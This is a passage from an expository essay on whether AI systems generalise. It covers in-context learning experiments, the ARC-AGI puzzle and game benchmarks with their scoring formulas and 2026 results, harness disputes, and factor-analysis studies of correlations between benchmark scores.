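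Another mixture contained straight lines and sine waves. The model could continue either, but when the researchers added a line and a wave together, it made erratic predictions that the examples did not support. It gave reasonable answers only when one of the two dominated. Models trained on waves also failed on frequencies that were extremely rare in training. Yadlowsky and colleagues conclude that in-context learning may depend more on how much the training data covers than on a basic ability to generalise.

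The results are consistent if generalising to new numbers is much easier than generalising to a new kind of rule. Goddard and colleagues similarly suggest that success depends on the type of change between training and testing. The model's failure to recognise the sum of a line and a wave from a few points shows that training a model on two skills does not automatically enable it to combine them, although a person who had learned about lines and waves might also fail.

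The match between training and test tasks also determines whether extra variety helps. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) derived a formula for the error of a simplified transformer. Part of the formula measures the mismatch between the coefficients that vary in training and those that vary in the test. A rough version divides each coefficient's test variance by its training variance, then averages the results. Suppose two coefficients have training variances of 1.5 and 0.5. If only the first varies in the test, with variance 2, the mismatch is (2/1.5 + 0)/2, or about 0.7. If only the second varies, also with variance 2, the mismatch is (0 + 2/0.5)/2 = 2.

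The full measure also predicted the errors of ordinary transformers. In the simplified model, adding training tasks lowered the error when the match was good, but could raise it when the match was poor. Training on the same kind of task as the test did not always work best.

### Generalisation that fades

Chan and colleagues noticed that some models learned in context early in training and then came to rely more on memorised labels. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) describes the general pattern. If a model can solve its training tasks either by using the context or by memorising the answers, it starts with the context and gradually switches. Its performance on new tasks then declines as training continues.

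Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain both the diversity threshold and the fading as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. They trained transformers on three families of tasks: regression, classification, and predicting the colours of balls drawn from an urn. They found that a model's predictions were close to a mixture of the memorising solution M and the general solution G:

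$$\text{prediction}=\sigma(\eta)\,M+\big(1-\sigma(\eta)\big)\,G,\qquad \eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\Delta K^{\beta}.$$

The function σ turns any number η into a share between 0 and 1. N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising solution's error is on the training tasks. The last term is how much more complex the memorising solution is. The researchers estimated this by compressing the code and data needed for each solution. They fitted the constants α, β and γ to the transformers' behaviour.

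Early in training N is small, so the complexity term dominates and the model stays close to the simpler general solution. As N grows, the accuracy term matters more and the model moves towards memorising. With more training tasks, the memorising solution has more to store and usually a smaller accuracy advantage, so the switch happens much later. It may never happen if the two solutions give almost the same answers on the training tasks. With only three fitted constants, the formula accounted for about 97% of the variation in the regression models' predictions.

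Wurgaft and colleagues dispute a claim by Raventós and colleagues. In the urn task, they saw a slow drift towards memorising even when there were many training tasks, which suggests that a model above the threshold may still switch to memorising if trained for longer. Raventós and colleagues had checked for this by training small models four times as long, and the threshold did not move. The experiments used different tasks, so both results could be right. Wurgaft and colleagues also found that wider networks memorised more, so making a model larger without changing its training data does not necessarily make it better at new tasks.

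Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, propose that the general solution is a partly learned version of the memorising one. They analysed kernel regression, a simpler learning method, because they could calculate the order in which it learns each part of a pattern. It first predicts from the average of the training tasks, then learns a simple relationship that nearly matches ridge regression, and only later learns the details that distinguish one training task from another. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports a similar order in transformers trained on sequences of symbols. Almost all began close to a simple general strategy, and those with few training tasks then began to memorise.

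Turnbull and Simon tested their explanation on transformers with 256 training tasks. When the tasks were drawn at random from a bell curve, the model generalised and then began to memorise. When they adjusted these tasks so that their finer statistics matched the bell curve more closely, the model kept generalising throughout training. A simpler network learned to generalise from four carefully chosen tasks, each with three coefficients. On this view, a large number of tasks helps mainly because it represents the whole range more evenly. The theory covers only linear regression, where the general solution is simple. If the general method for a harder kind of task is more complicated than a list of answers, a model might memorise first.

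### Induction heads

A small transformer can learn to do regression, but this does not show that large language models use the same method. Researchers have found a simpler mechanism, the induction head, in real language models. It is a type of attention head, a component that brings information from earlier in the text to the current position. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely to come next. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Tolliver" once, an induction head makes "Tolliver" more likely the next time "Mrs" appears.

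Raventós and colleagues cite research on induction heads as one explanation of how models learn in context. The copying that induction heads do would help a model reuse names, labels and layouts from a prompt, and bursty text offers many opportunities to copy. But copying is not enough to fit a line. Given (1, 5) and (2, 10), a model asked for the value at 3 should answer 15, which is not in the prompt. Adding in base 9 also requires more than copying, so induction heads can explain only part of what large models do.

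### From invented tasks to internet text

The experiments show that a network trained only to predict the next item can learn a method that works on tasks it has never seen, even when memorising would give a lower training error. The fact that a model was trained by prediction therefore does not show that its few-shot learning is merely retrieval.

Experiments on artificial tasks show how much training a model can need before it can learn from examples in a prompt. The transformer that Garg and colleagues trained could learn a new rule from 20 to 40 examples, but only after training on 32 million prompts, which taught it just one family of rules.

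The thresholds cannot be applied directly to language models. Raventós and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to divide internet text into tasks, so the tasks cannot be counted, nor can a new one's distance from the rest be measured. They think language models may still be able to perform many tasks quite unlike their training text. Yadlowsky and colleagues are more doubtful, but acknowledge that kinds of task and combinations of them are hard to define in language. When they tried to train a model on numbers presented as tokens, the form in which language models receive text, it barely learned.

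The disagreement would matter for a task such as applying the laws of a fictional country. If models trained on real legal systems only need to adjust what they know, the task is like fitting a line with a new slope, and the results of Goddard and colleagues are encouraging. If the task combines skills in a way that training never covered, it is more like fitting the sum of a line and a wave. The toy experiments do not show which comparison is right.

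*In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026) cites several studies in which transformers trained on large numbers of synthetic tasks did well on real-world tasks without retraining. Training on synthetic tasks can therefore prepare a model for real data, at least when the synthetic tasks are similar enough to the real ones.

The fading results are harder to apply to large language models. Internet text may be so varied that a model trained on it would never switch to memorising, a possibility that the formula by Wurgaft and colleagues allows. But training a model for much longer on a narrow set of tasks could make it worse at learning new ones while its scores on familiar tasks kept rising.

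High scores on familiar tasks, such as GPT-3's on ordinary addition, are weak evidence of which solution a model has learned. In the artificial task, researchers could find out by testing the model on a slope that was missing from training. For a model trained on much of the internet, an equivalent test usually requires inventing a new kind of problem.

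## Tests built from unfamiliar puzzles and games

Chollet had set out to invent new kinds of problem in 2019, a year before GPT-3. *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency and gives a formula for it. Leaving out the weights for different tasks and levels of skill, the formula is roughly

$$\text{intelligence}\approx\text{average over tasks of }\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}.$$

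Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the information it receives while learning the task. Generalisation difficulty is how much of the solution goes beyond that experience. Suppose two chess programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same rating, one after a hundred games and the other after ten million. They are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent by this measure. A program that only looks up memorised answers scores zero, no matter how many it gets right.

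Chollet defines these quantities using the lengths of the shortest computer programs that would do certain jobs, but nobody can calculate those lengths in general. As a practical alternative, the paper introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, a test that needs few priors and gives every test-taker the same small amount of experience.

### An example puzzle

Each puzzle shows about three pairs of grids. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the left grid into the right one, and the test-taker has to apply that rule to a new grid. The puzzle below is a small invented example. People see coloured squares, with green for 3 and yellow for 4, while language models usually receive the digits.

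```
Pair 1     0 3 3 3 0        0 3 3 3 0
           0 3 0 3 0   =>   0 3 4 3 0
           0 3 3 3 0        0 3 3 3 0

Pair 2     3 3 3 0 0        3 3 3 0 0
           3 0 0 0 0   =>   3 0 0 0 0
           3 3 3 0 0        3 3 3 0 0

Pair 3     3 3 3 3 0        3 3 3 3 0
           3 0 0 3 0   =>   3 4 4 3 0
           3 3 3 3 0        3 3 3 3 0

Test       3 3 3 3 3 0
           3 0 3 0 0 0   =>   ?
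           3 3 3 3 3 0
```

The simplest rule that fits all three pairs is to colour yellow any area that green completely encloses. The first pair would also fit a rule that colours any gap in a green shape yellow, but the gap in the second pair is open on the right and stays empty. The first two pairs would also fit a rule that colours a cell yellow when it has green on all four sides, but each yellow cell in the third pair has another yellow cell beside it. In the test grid, green completely encloses only the single cell on the left.

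The test-taker gets two attempts, and an attempt counts only if every cell is right. Real grids are often much larger, up to 30 by 30 cells with ten colours. The puzzles require no language or facts about the world, but they do assume what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object or of inside and outside. Every puzzle has its own rule so that ARC would measure task learning, with as little help as possible from task recognition.

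### From 20% to 91%

The program that won the first ARC contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. Language models did worse, with GPT-3 scoring 0% and GPT-4o, released in 2024, scoring about 5%. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the newest base models still did poorly on these puzzles in March 2026. Chollet co-founded the foundation, which now runs the tests and an annual contest.

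Scores started to rise quickly in 2024, when the best result in that year's contest went from 33% to 55.5% (ARC Prize, 2024). The breakthrough was test-time training, in which a system changes its weights for each new puzzle, using the puzzle's own examples as training data. With the puzzle above, it could hide the third answer and practise predicting it from the first two pairs, then do the same for the other two answers, which makes three exercises. Turning and reflecting all the grids gives eight versions of each exercise, or 24 in total, and swapping colours consistently gives thousands more. After training briefly on these, the system answers the real question and can then discard the weight changes.

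Test-time training learns from a few examples by updating the network's weights, which in-context learning does not change. The success of test-time training suggested that the networks of the time could learn unfamiliar rules better through extra training than from a prompt.

In December 2024, Chollet announced that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had scored 75.7% on the ARC puzzles, and 87.5% when it used about 170 times as much computation. GPT-4o had scored 5%. The gain came from training o3 to reason at length, which let it try out and reject many possible rules before answering, rather than from a larger text predictor. OpenAI had also trained o3 on part of the public set of puzzles, so the format was not new to it.

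The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The puzzles have the same format as the original ones, but their rules interact or take several steps to apply. People need about 300 seconds for a typical puzzle, compared with 30 for the originals. The winning entry in that year's contest scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The entry came from a team at Nvidia, which had trained a model with 4 billion weights on artificial puzzles and added test-time training.

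Larger models soon went further. The company Poetiq built a system around OpenAI's GPT-5.2 that scored 75%, above the average human tester's 60%, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 contest, whose results came out on December 4, with 91.25% on the hidden puzzles. Three other teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same winning score.

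*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. Several copies of an open Chinese model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, each write and test programs that transform the grids. Another agent inspects the solutions and revises the answers. ARC suits this approach because a system can run a proposed program on the example pairs and discard it if any output is wrong. Frieder's system ran without internet access on four modest graphics processors.

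### Very small networks

Some systems that do fairly well on ARC are far too small to be general in any ordinary sense. The Tiny Recursive Model by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau has about 7 million weights, 25,000 times fewer than GPT-3. It repeatedly passes a draft answer and a set of working numbers through the same small network to improve the draft. ARC Prize lists its scores as about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

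CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and colleagues, has 76,000 weights and no pretraining. It starts from scratch on each puzzle and searches for the shortest description of the grids it is given, on the principle that a short description has probably captured the rule. It then uses that description to produce the missing grid. It solved between 20% and 34% of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, depending on the set, and about 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

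In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde reports training a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half, using the examples from both the practice puzzles and the test puzzles. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger (2026) used program search instead of a neural network. Their search solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, taking 30 seconds of processor time on each.

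The Tiny Recursive Model scored several times higher than GPT-4o on ARC-AGI-1, even though it cannot read a sentence. An ARC score alone is therefore not evidence of broad ability.

It is harder to say whether the small systems are intelligent in Chollet's sense. They need very little data, which counts in their favour. But people who knew ARC well designed them for coloured grids, and the designers' knowledge of the puzzles counts as priors, even though it isn't reflected in the number of weights or the size of the training set. Small networks have kept improving. Faisal reports that one with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard in 2026.

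For these reasons, ARC is better evidence of generality when the system being tested was not built for ARC. The foundation came to doubt that large commercial models meet this condition, even though their developers built them for other work.

### Practice on similar puzzles

A hidden test set prevents a model from memorising the answers, but its developer can still train it on a vast number of similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a process in which a model generates and solves new puzzles in the ARC format, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, few of the hidden puzzles will be very different from anything in training. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that this happened with the leading reasoning models, whether or not their developers intended it.

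In a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only grids of digits and did not mention ARC or colours. However, the model's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC uses for those digits.

That is good evidence that Gemini's training data included ARC material, but much weaker evidence of practice on millions of puzzles, because the colour code has been public since 2019 and a model could have learned it from ordinary web pages. There is more direct evidence of practice with other systems. OpenAI trained o3 on public ARC puzzles, and the 2025 contest winners openly generated artificial ones. Training of this kind can clearly raise scores, but nobody outside the companies knows how much of the leading models' improvement it explains.

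The foundation also argued more broadly that reasoning models can automate work in a domain only if the base model knows enough about it and training can check answers exactly. Mathematics and programming meet both conditions. On this view, a model's ability to reason depends on what its training covered, whereas a person can reason about something entirely new. If so, a test in an unfamiliar format should have revealed the difference.

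### Games without instructions

The foundation released that test, ARC-AGI-3, on March 25, 2026. It consists of 135 simple video games, 25 public and 110 hidden. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The game changes only when the player acts. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win, and a language model is told little more than that it is playing a game and should try to win.

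A player has to experiment to work out the rules and the goal, then plan a route to it. Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and later ones require the player to combine what they learned earlier. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols. They also checked that the games differed enough from each other. If one program could solve two games and was less than half the combined length of two separate solutions, the games were probably too similar.

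The score depends on how many actions a player needs, compared with people who were also playing for the first time. If the human baseline for level l is h actions and the AI system takes a actions, its score for the level is

$$S_l=\min\!\left(1.15,\ \Big(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\Big)^2\right).$$

A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Unfinished levels score zero. According to the text of *ARC-AGI-3*, a level can earn at most 115%, but the printed formula applies the cap before squaring.

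Later levels count for more. In a game with n levels, of which the system completes the first k, the score is

$$E=\min\!\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right),$$

and the final result is the average over all games. The first term stops a system from making up for unfinished levels by being very quick on the others. Suppose a game has five levels and the baselines for the first three are 10, 20 and 30 actions. A system finishes them in 10, 40 and 60 actions, then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.25, so its score for the game is (1 + 0.5 + 0.75)/15, or 15%, although it completed three levels out of five.

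ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summarised the first results as 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI. Finishing just the first of five levels as efficiently as the baseline would earn nearly 7%, so the models were failing almost completely. The 100% for humans means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game solved it, not that a typical person solved them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people finished all the levels in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games, which are easier than the hidden ones. All 10 people who tried one game solved it, but only 2 of 14 solved another. ARC Prize revised or dropped games that too few people could solve but had no matching rule for games that were hard for people and easy for machines, so the selection favoured people.

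The baseline for each level is now the median result among players who completed it. Until April 2026 it was the second-best player's result, which could depend on luck. The change raised scores by about half a percentage point.

### The scores and the two harnesses

Scores stayed below 1% in the spring and then rose very fast. The table gives results with the foundation's standard harness and, where available, with one that uses the developer's own system for managing a model's memory.

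| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models at launch | 0.26% | |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

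The GPT-5.5 result is from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and Faisal reports the December ones.

The dispute over harnesses began in July. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics, and its developers wondered why it was so bad at simple games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to memory. The standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only its past moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again on nearly every turn.

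OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its own products. One keeps the private reasoning, and the other summarises old material when the record gets too long. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the same games. It argued that benchmarks should use these settings because they match how it trains its models and how people use them.

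The foundation kept its harness plain because a shared harness makes models from different companies comparable, and because an AGI should not need outside help designed for a particular task. A specialised harness can also make a model look more general than it is. In an example from *ARC-AGI-3*, a harness that researchers at Duke University developed with three of the public games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but left it at 0% on another. The harness in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far and plan with it. The paper reported 99% on the public games in July, when the best official score with the standard harness was far lower.

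These are good reasons to exclude harnesses built for the test, but OpenAI's settings were not built for it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet considered general settings fair if they were available to all of a company's customers and reports stated the settings and the cost. The article's headline comparison was less fair, because Sol's 38.3% came from the easier public games, while Opus 5's 30.2% apparently came from hidden ones.

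When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it on the hidden games with the standard harness and with OpenAI's memory features. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at six levels of reasoning effort. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness, and between 96.7% and 99.9% with the memory features. With those features, even the lowest setting, which used no extra reasoning, beat the best standard result by 34 points. It seems that Astra could learn nearly all the games and scored lower with the standard harness mostly because it lost its record of what it had worked out.

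The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that the 99.9% belongs to an assembled system rather than to the model OpenAI sells. It also points out that many reports, including The Next Web's own, compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though the two came from different harnesses. The like-for-like increase was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

The standard harness is better for comparing companies, but the developer's memory features seem fairer for comparing AI with people, because the human players did not forget their reasoning after each move. A system that has to write down everything it needs to remember is tested on note-taking as well as learning. Note-taking is also a useful skill, and models still differed greatly in it in the December results. Under both harnesses, scores rose very sharply within nine months.

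### What Astra did efficiently

At its highest reasoning setting and with OpenAI's memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation found that once a leading model has learned a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected even an AI system able to solve the games to explore far more than people do.

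In its notes, Astra invented a compact shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", where the first number in each step was the colour of a moving part. In a separate test, the foundation let Astra run code. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes and another to predict the guards' patrols, then checked their predictions against what it saw.

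Astra learned new games from less experience than most people needed, by the measure closest to Chollet's definition. But that measure counts only actions in the game, not thinking or anything the model learned in training. The best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, compared with roughly $13 for paying a person to make an attempt. Whether Astra's training counts as experience depends, as with GPT-3's pretraining, on how much of it was relevant to the task, which the score does not measure.

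### Whether reasoning depends on familiar domains

The results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the foundation's claim that a model's reasoning is tied to what its training covered. In the spring of 2026, the foundation wrote that even the latest reasoning models showed "limited ability to cover novel domains". Less than six months later, Astra was adapting to hidden games that the designers had deliberately made different from both the public games and existing video games.

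A defender of the claim could suppose that Astra trained on similar games. The foundation had released a preview of ARC-AGI-3 in July 2025, so developers had over a year to generate their own versions. As with the ARC puzzles, training on enough varied games could leave few hidden ones that were new to the model. There is no evidence of such training as direct as Gemini's use of the colour code, but the scores do not rule it out.

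Frieder's entry in the 2026 contest provides some evidence that an open model running on a single graphics processor can learn most of the contest's games from what it writes down while playing. The agents learned each new game only through their prompts and their own files, where they recorded confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs. Frieder did not train any weights on the test games, and the system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. The evidence is limited because Frieder had designed the system for ARC, and one of the selected submissions used weights from additional reinforcement learning.

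A second defence is that training had covered the relevant skills, even if it had not covered the games. Astra and Frieder's agents both turned an unfamiliar game into something like a program, and programming is among the domains that model training covers best. The games also give an exact signal of success when a level ends, so on this reading the foundation's two conditions still held. But if knowing how to program counts as coverage of any world that a program can describe, then training already covers a great many unfamiliar problems, and the claim predicts much less than it seemed to.

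The rest of the claim is about problems without fixed rules or a clear signal of success. ARC-AGI-3 does not test these, because its games are deterministic and have definite goals. The foundation describes Astra as a step change in what leading models can do, but gives this limit as a reason for "not claiming that it is AGI". It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal says the new tasks require a system to come up with new ideas rather than apply known ones.

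## Whether scores on many tests reflect one general ability

Each ARC test involves only one kind of task. To study breadth, researchers compare many models on many tests, and they have repeatedly found that models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. People show the same pattern, which many psychologists explain by general intelligence, so language models might also have a single general ability.

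### From correlations to a general factor

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. In people, scores on different kinds of mental test have an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023).

Factor analysis is a statistical method that looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could produce such correlations. In the simplest case there is only one factor, g, and the score on test j is

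$$\text{score}_j=\lambda_j\,g+e_j.$$

The loading λ_j is how strongly test j reflects the general factor g, and e_j is everything specific to that test. If g and the scores each have variance 1, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, and the factor accounts for a share λ_j² of the variation in each test. Three tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would correlate at 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, and the factor would account for 81%, 64% and 49% of their variation, or about 65% on average. Researchers estimate the loadings from the correlations. In people, a general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in test scores.

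*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) applied factor analysis to the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors fitted the scores best and together accounted for 82% of the variation. The researchers interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next token of ordinary text).

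Across 29 models, comprehension and reasoning correlated at 0.51, but reasoning and language modelling correlated at only 0.22, and with so few models the true value of the second correlation could be zero. This is some evidence against Gwern's argument that better prediction brings better reasoning, though the sample is too small to be conclusive. Instruction-tuned models also tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting text. If a single ability lay behind both, the same training should not improve one and worsen the other.

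Ilić and Gignac found a much stronger general factor. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. Scores on 12 tests all correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. It may have been stronger than in people partly because many of the tests had hundreds of questions, which reduces the effect of chance. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was lower, at 0.63.

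The tests were also rather alike. None involved spatial ability, and nine of the 12 came from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam on which models can score higher just by practising the format. The three tests of specialised knowledge correlated at 0.98 or more, though they covered subjects as different as law and health. Ilić and Gignac therefore called their factor "artificial general ability" rather than intelligence, and left open whether it mainly reflected what the models had been taught.

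Results for newer models are similar. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 popular benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. The paper treats this as strong evidence of a general capability, but also as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

Burnell and colleagues found three factors where others found one. The *ADELE technical blog*, which discusses methods for evaluating AI, attributes the difference to studies that do not meet the preconditions of factor analysis. One precondition is a set of tests that covers most aspects of intelligence, which psychologists took decades to assemble for people. The tasks that Burnell and colleagues used included direct measures of text prediction, unlike the 12 tests in the larger study, so it is unsurprising that only the smaller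 study found a factor for it.

A general factor is more convincing if it predicts results on a different kind of task. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) studied about 100 public models and found that a few underlying dimensions were enough to describe their performance. Model families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned training computation into capability. The study could also precisely predict how well models such as GPT-4 performed as agents from their results on simpler benchmarks. Agent tasks take many steps and are quite unlike exam questions, so this supports a broader kind of generality than correlations among exams do.

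### Putting different tests on one scale

Factor analysis works best when every model has taken every test, but developers stop using old benchmarks once they become too easy. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, although they had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairings. They assumed that each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α:

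$$\text{expected score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}.$$

A model whose capability (C) equals a benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50%. The slope (α) sets how quickly the score rises around that point. The method chooses the values of C, D and α that bring the expected scores as close as possible to the real ones. If some models have scores on both an old benchmark and a new one, those scores link the two, so the method can compare models that have no benchmark in common.

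The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues set them by giving WinoGrande, an older test of understanding ambiguous sentences, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-5's estimated capability on this scale is 2.65, so its expected score on WinoGrande is 1/(1 + e^(−2.65)), or 93%. Suppose a hypothetical harder benchmark has a difficulty of 3.5 and a slope of 2. GPT-5's capability is 0.85 below that difficulty, and multiplying by the slope gives 1.7, so its expected score is 1/(1 + e^(1.7)), or 15%. The table adds GPT-4 and a hypothetical stronger model.

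| Model | Capability | WinoGrande | Invented hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 83% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 93% | 15% |
| Invented stronger model | 4.00 | 98% | 73% |

WinoGrande barely separates the two strongest models, while the hard benchmark separates them by 58 points.

One number per model described the real scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, the formula accounted for 71% of the variation on average. Ho and colleagues assumed that capability is one number because that was the simplest assumption to try, though they said this "is of course not the case". The result also depends on arbitrary decisions about what counts as one benchmark. Splitting a benchmark in half and entering the halves separately would roughly double its influence.

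The research organisation Epoch AI maintains a current version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). As of December 2026, Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. The benchmarks include the first two sets of ARC puzzles and CL-bench, the test of learning from unfamiliar documents. Epoch AI rescales scores so that guessing earns zero. It also allows for faulty questions, which made up 43% of the main part of the first version of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems.

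According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Two of its benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. A model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on the ARC puzzles, and about 35 more on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records that since November 4, 2026, Epoch has fitted the index with a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each score.

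On October 23, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166. By mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index. But when Hong (2026) tried them on Epoch's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, neither met Epoch's standard for an employee.

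Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability* objects that the formula creates these equal steps, so equal gains in score need not be equal gains in capability. Similarly, the difference in intelligence between IQs of 85 and 100 need not be the same as between 115 and 130. The essay also points out that people design benchmarks in response to the models they have, so the tests are not an independent measure.

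### Other reasons for scores to rise together

Scores on two tests can correlate because both depend on something else. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, newer language models have usually had more computation, more data and better training methods, which can raise their scores on many tests at once.

Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings of models on different benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for those in different categories. But Epoch warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. If scores on every benchmark correlated at 0.85 with the amount of training computation, and nothing else connected them, any two benchmarks would correlate at 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.72, which is close to the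 0.73 Epoch found.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that factor analysis and Ruan and colleagues' method both wrongly treat a model's scale as a capability. Its proposed alternative described the scores with a simpler statistical model than factor analysis needed, and predicted new results better than Ruan and colleagues' method.

Scale is probably not the whole explanation. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the number of weights correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, which corresponds to about 29% of the variation, although the amount and quality of training data would account for more. An explanation based on scale also doesn't rule out generality. If extra computation spent on predicting ordinary text makes a model better at law, arithmetic and programming together, the training has a general effect, whatever is happening inside the model.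 The correlation is much less interesting if developers used the extra computation to train on each subject separately.

The result also depends on which benchmarks are included. The index can use only tests with a score between 0 and 1, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Skills that are hard to mark, such as judging which of several projects is worth doing, are less likely to become benchmarks. Factor analysis also uses only the differences between models. If every model scored zero on a test of some ability, that test would correlate with nothing, and the general factor would look just as strong.

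A more basic objection dates from 1916, when the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear even when no general ability exists. Imagine N small skills that are entirely unrelated, and tests that each draw on a random selection of them. One test uses a share p of the skills and another uses a share q. They have about pqN skills in common, so if every skill counts equally, their correlation is roughly

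$$r\approx\frac{pqN}{\sqrt{pN}\,\sqrt{qN}}=\sqrt{p}\,\sqrt{q}.$$

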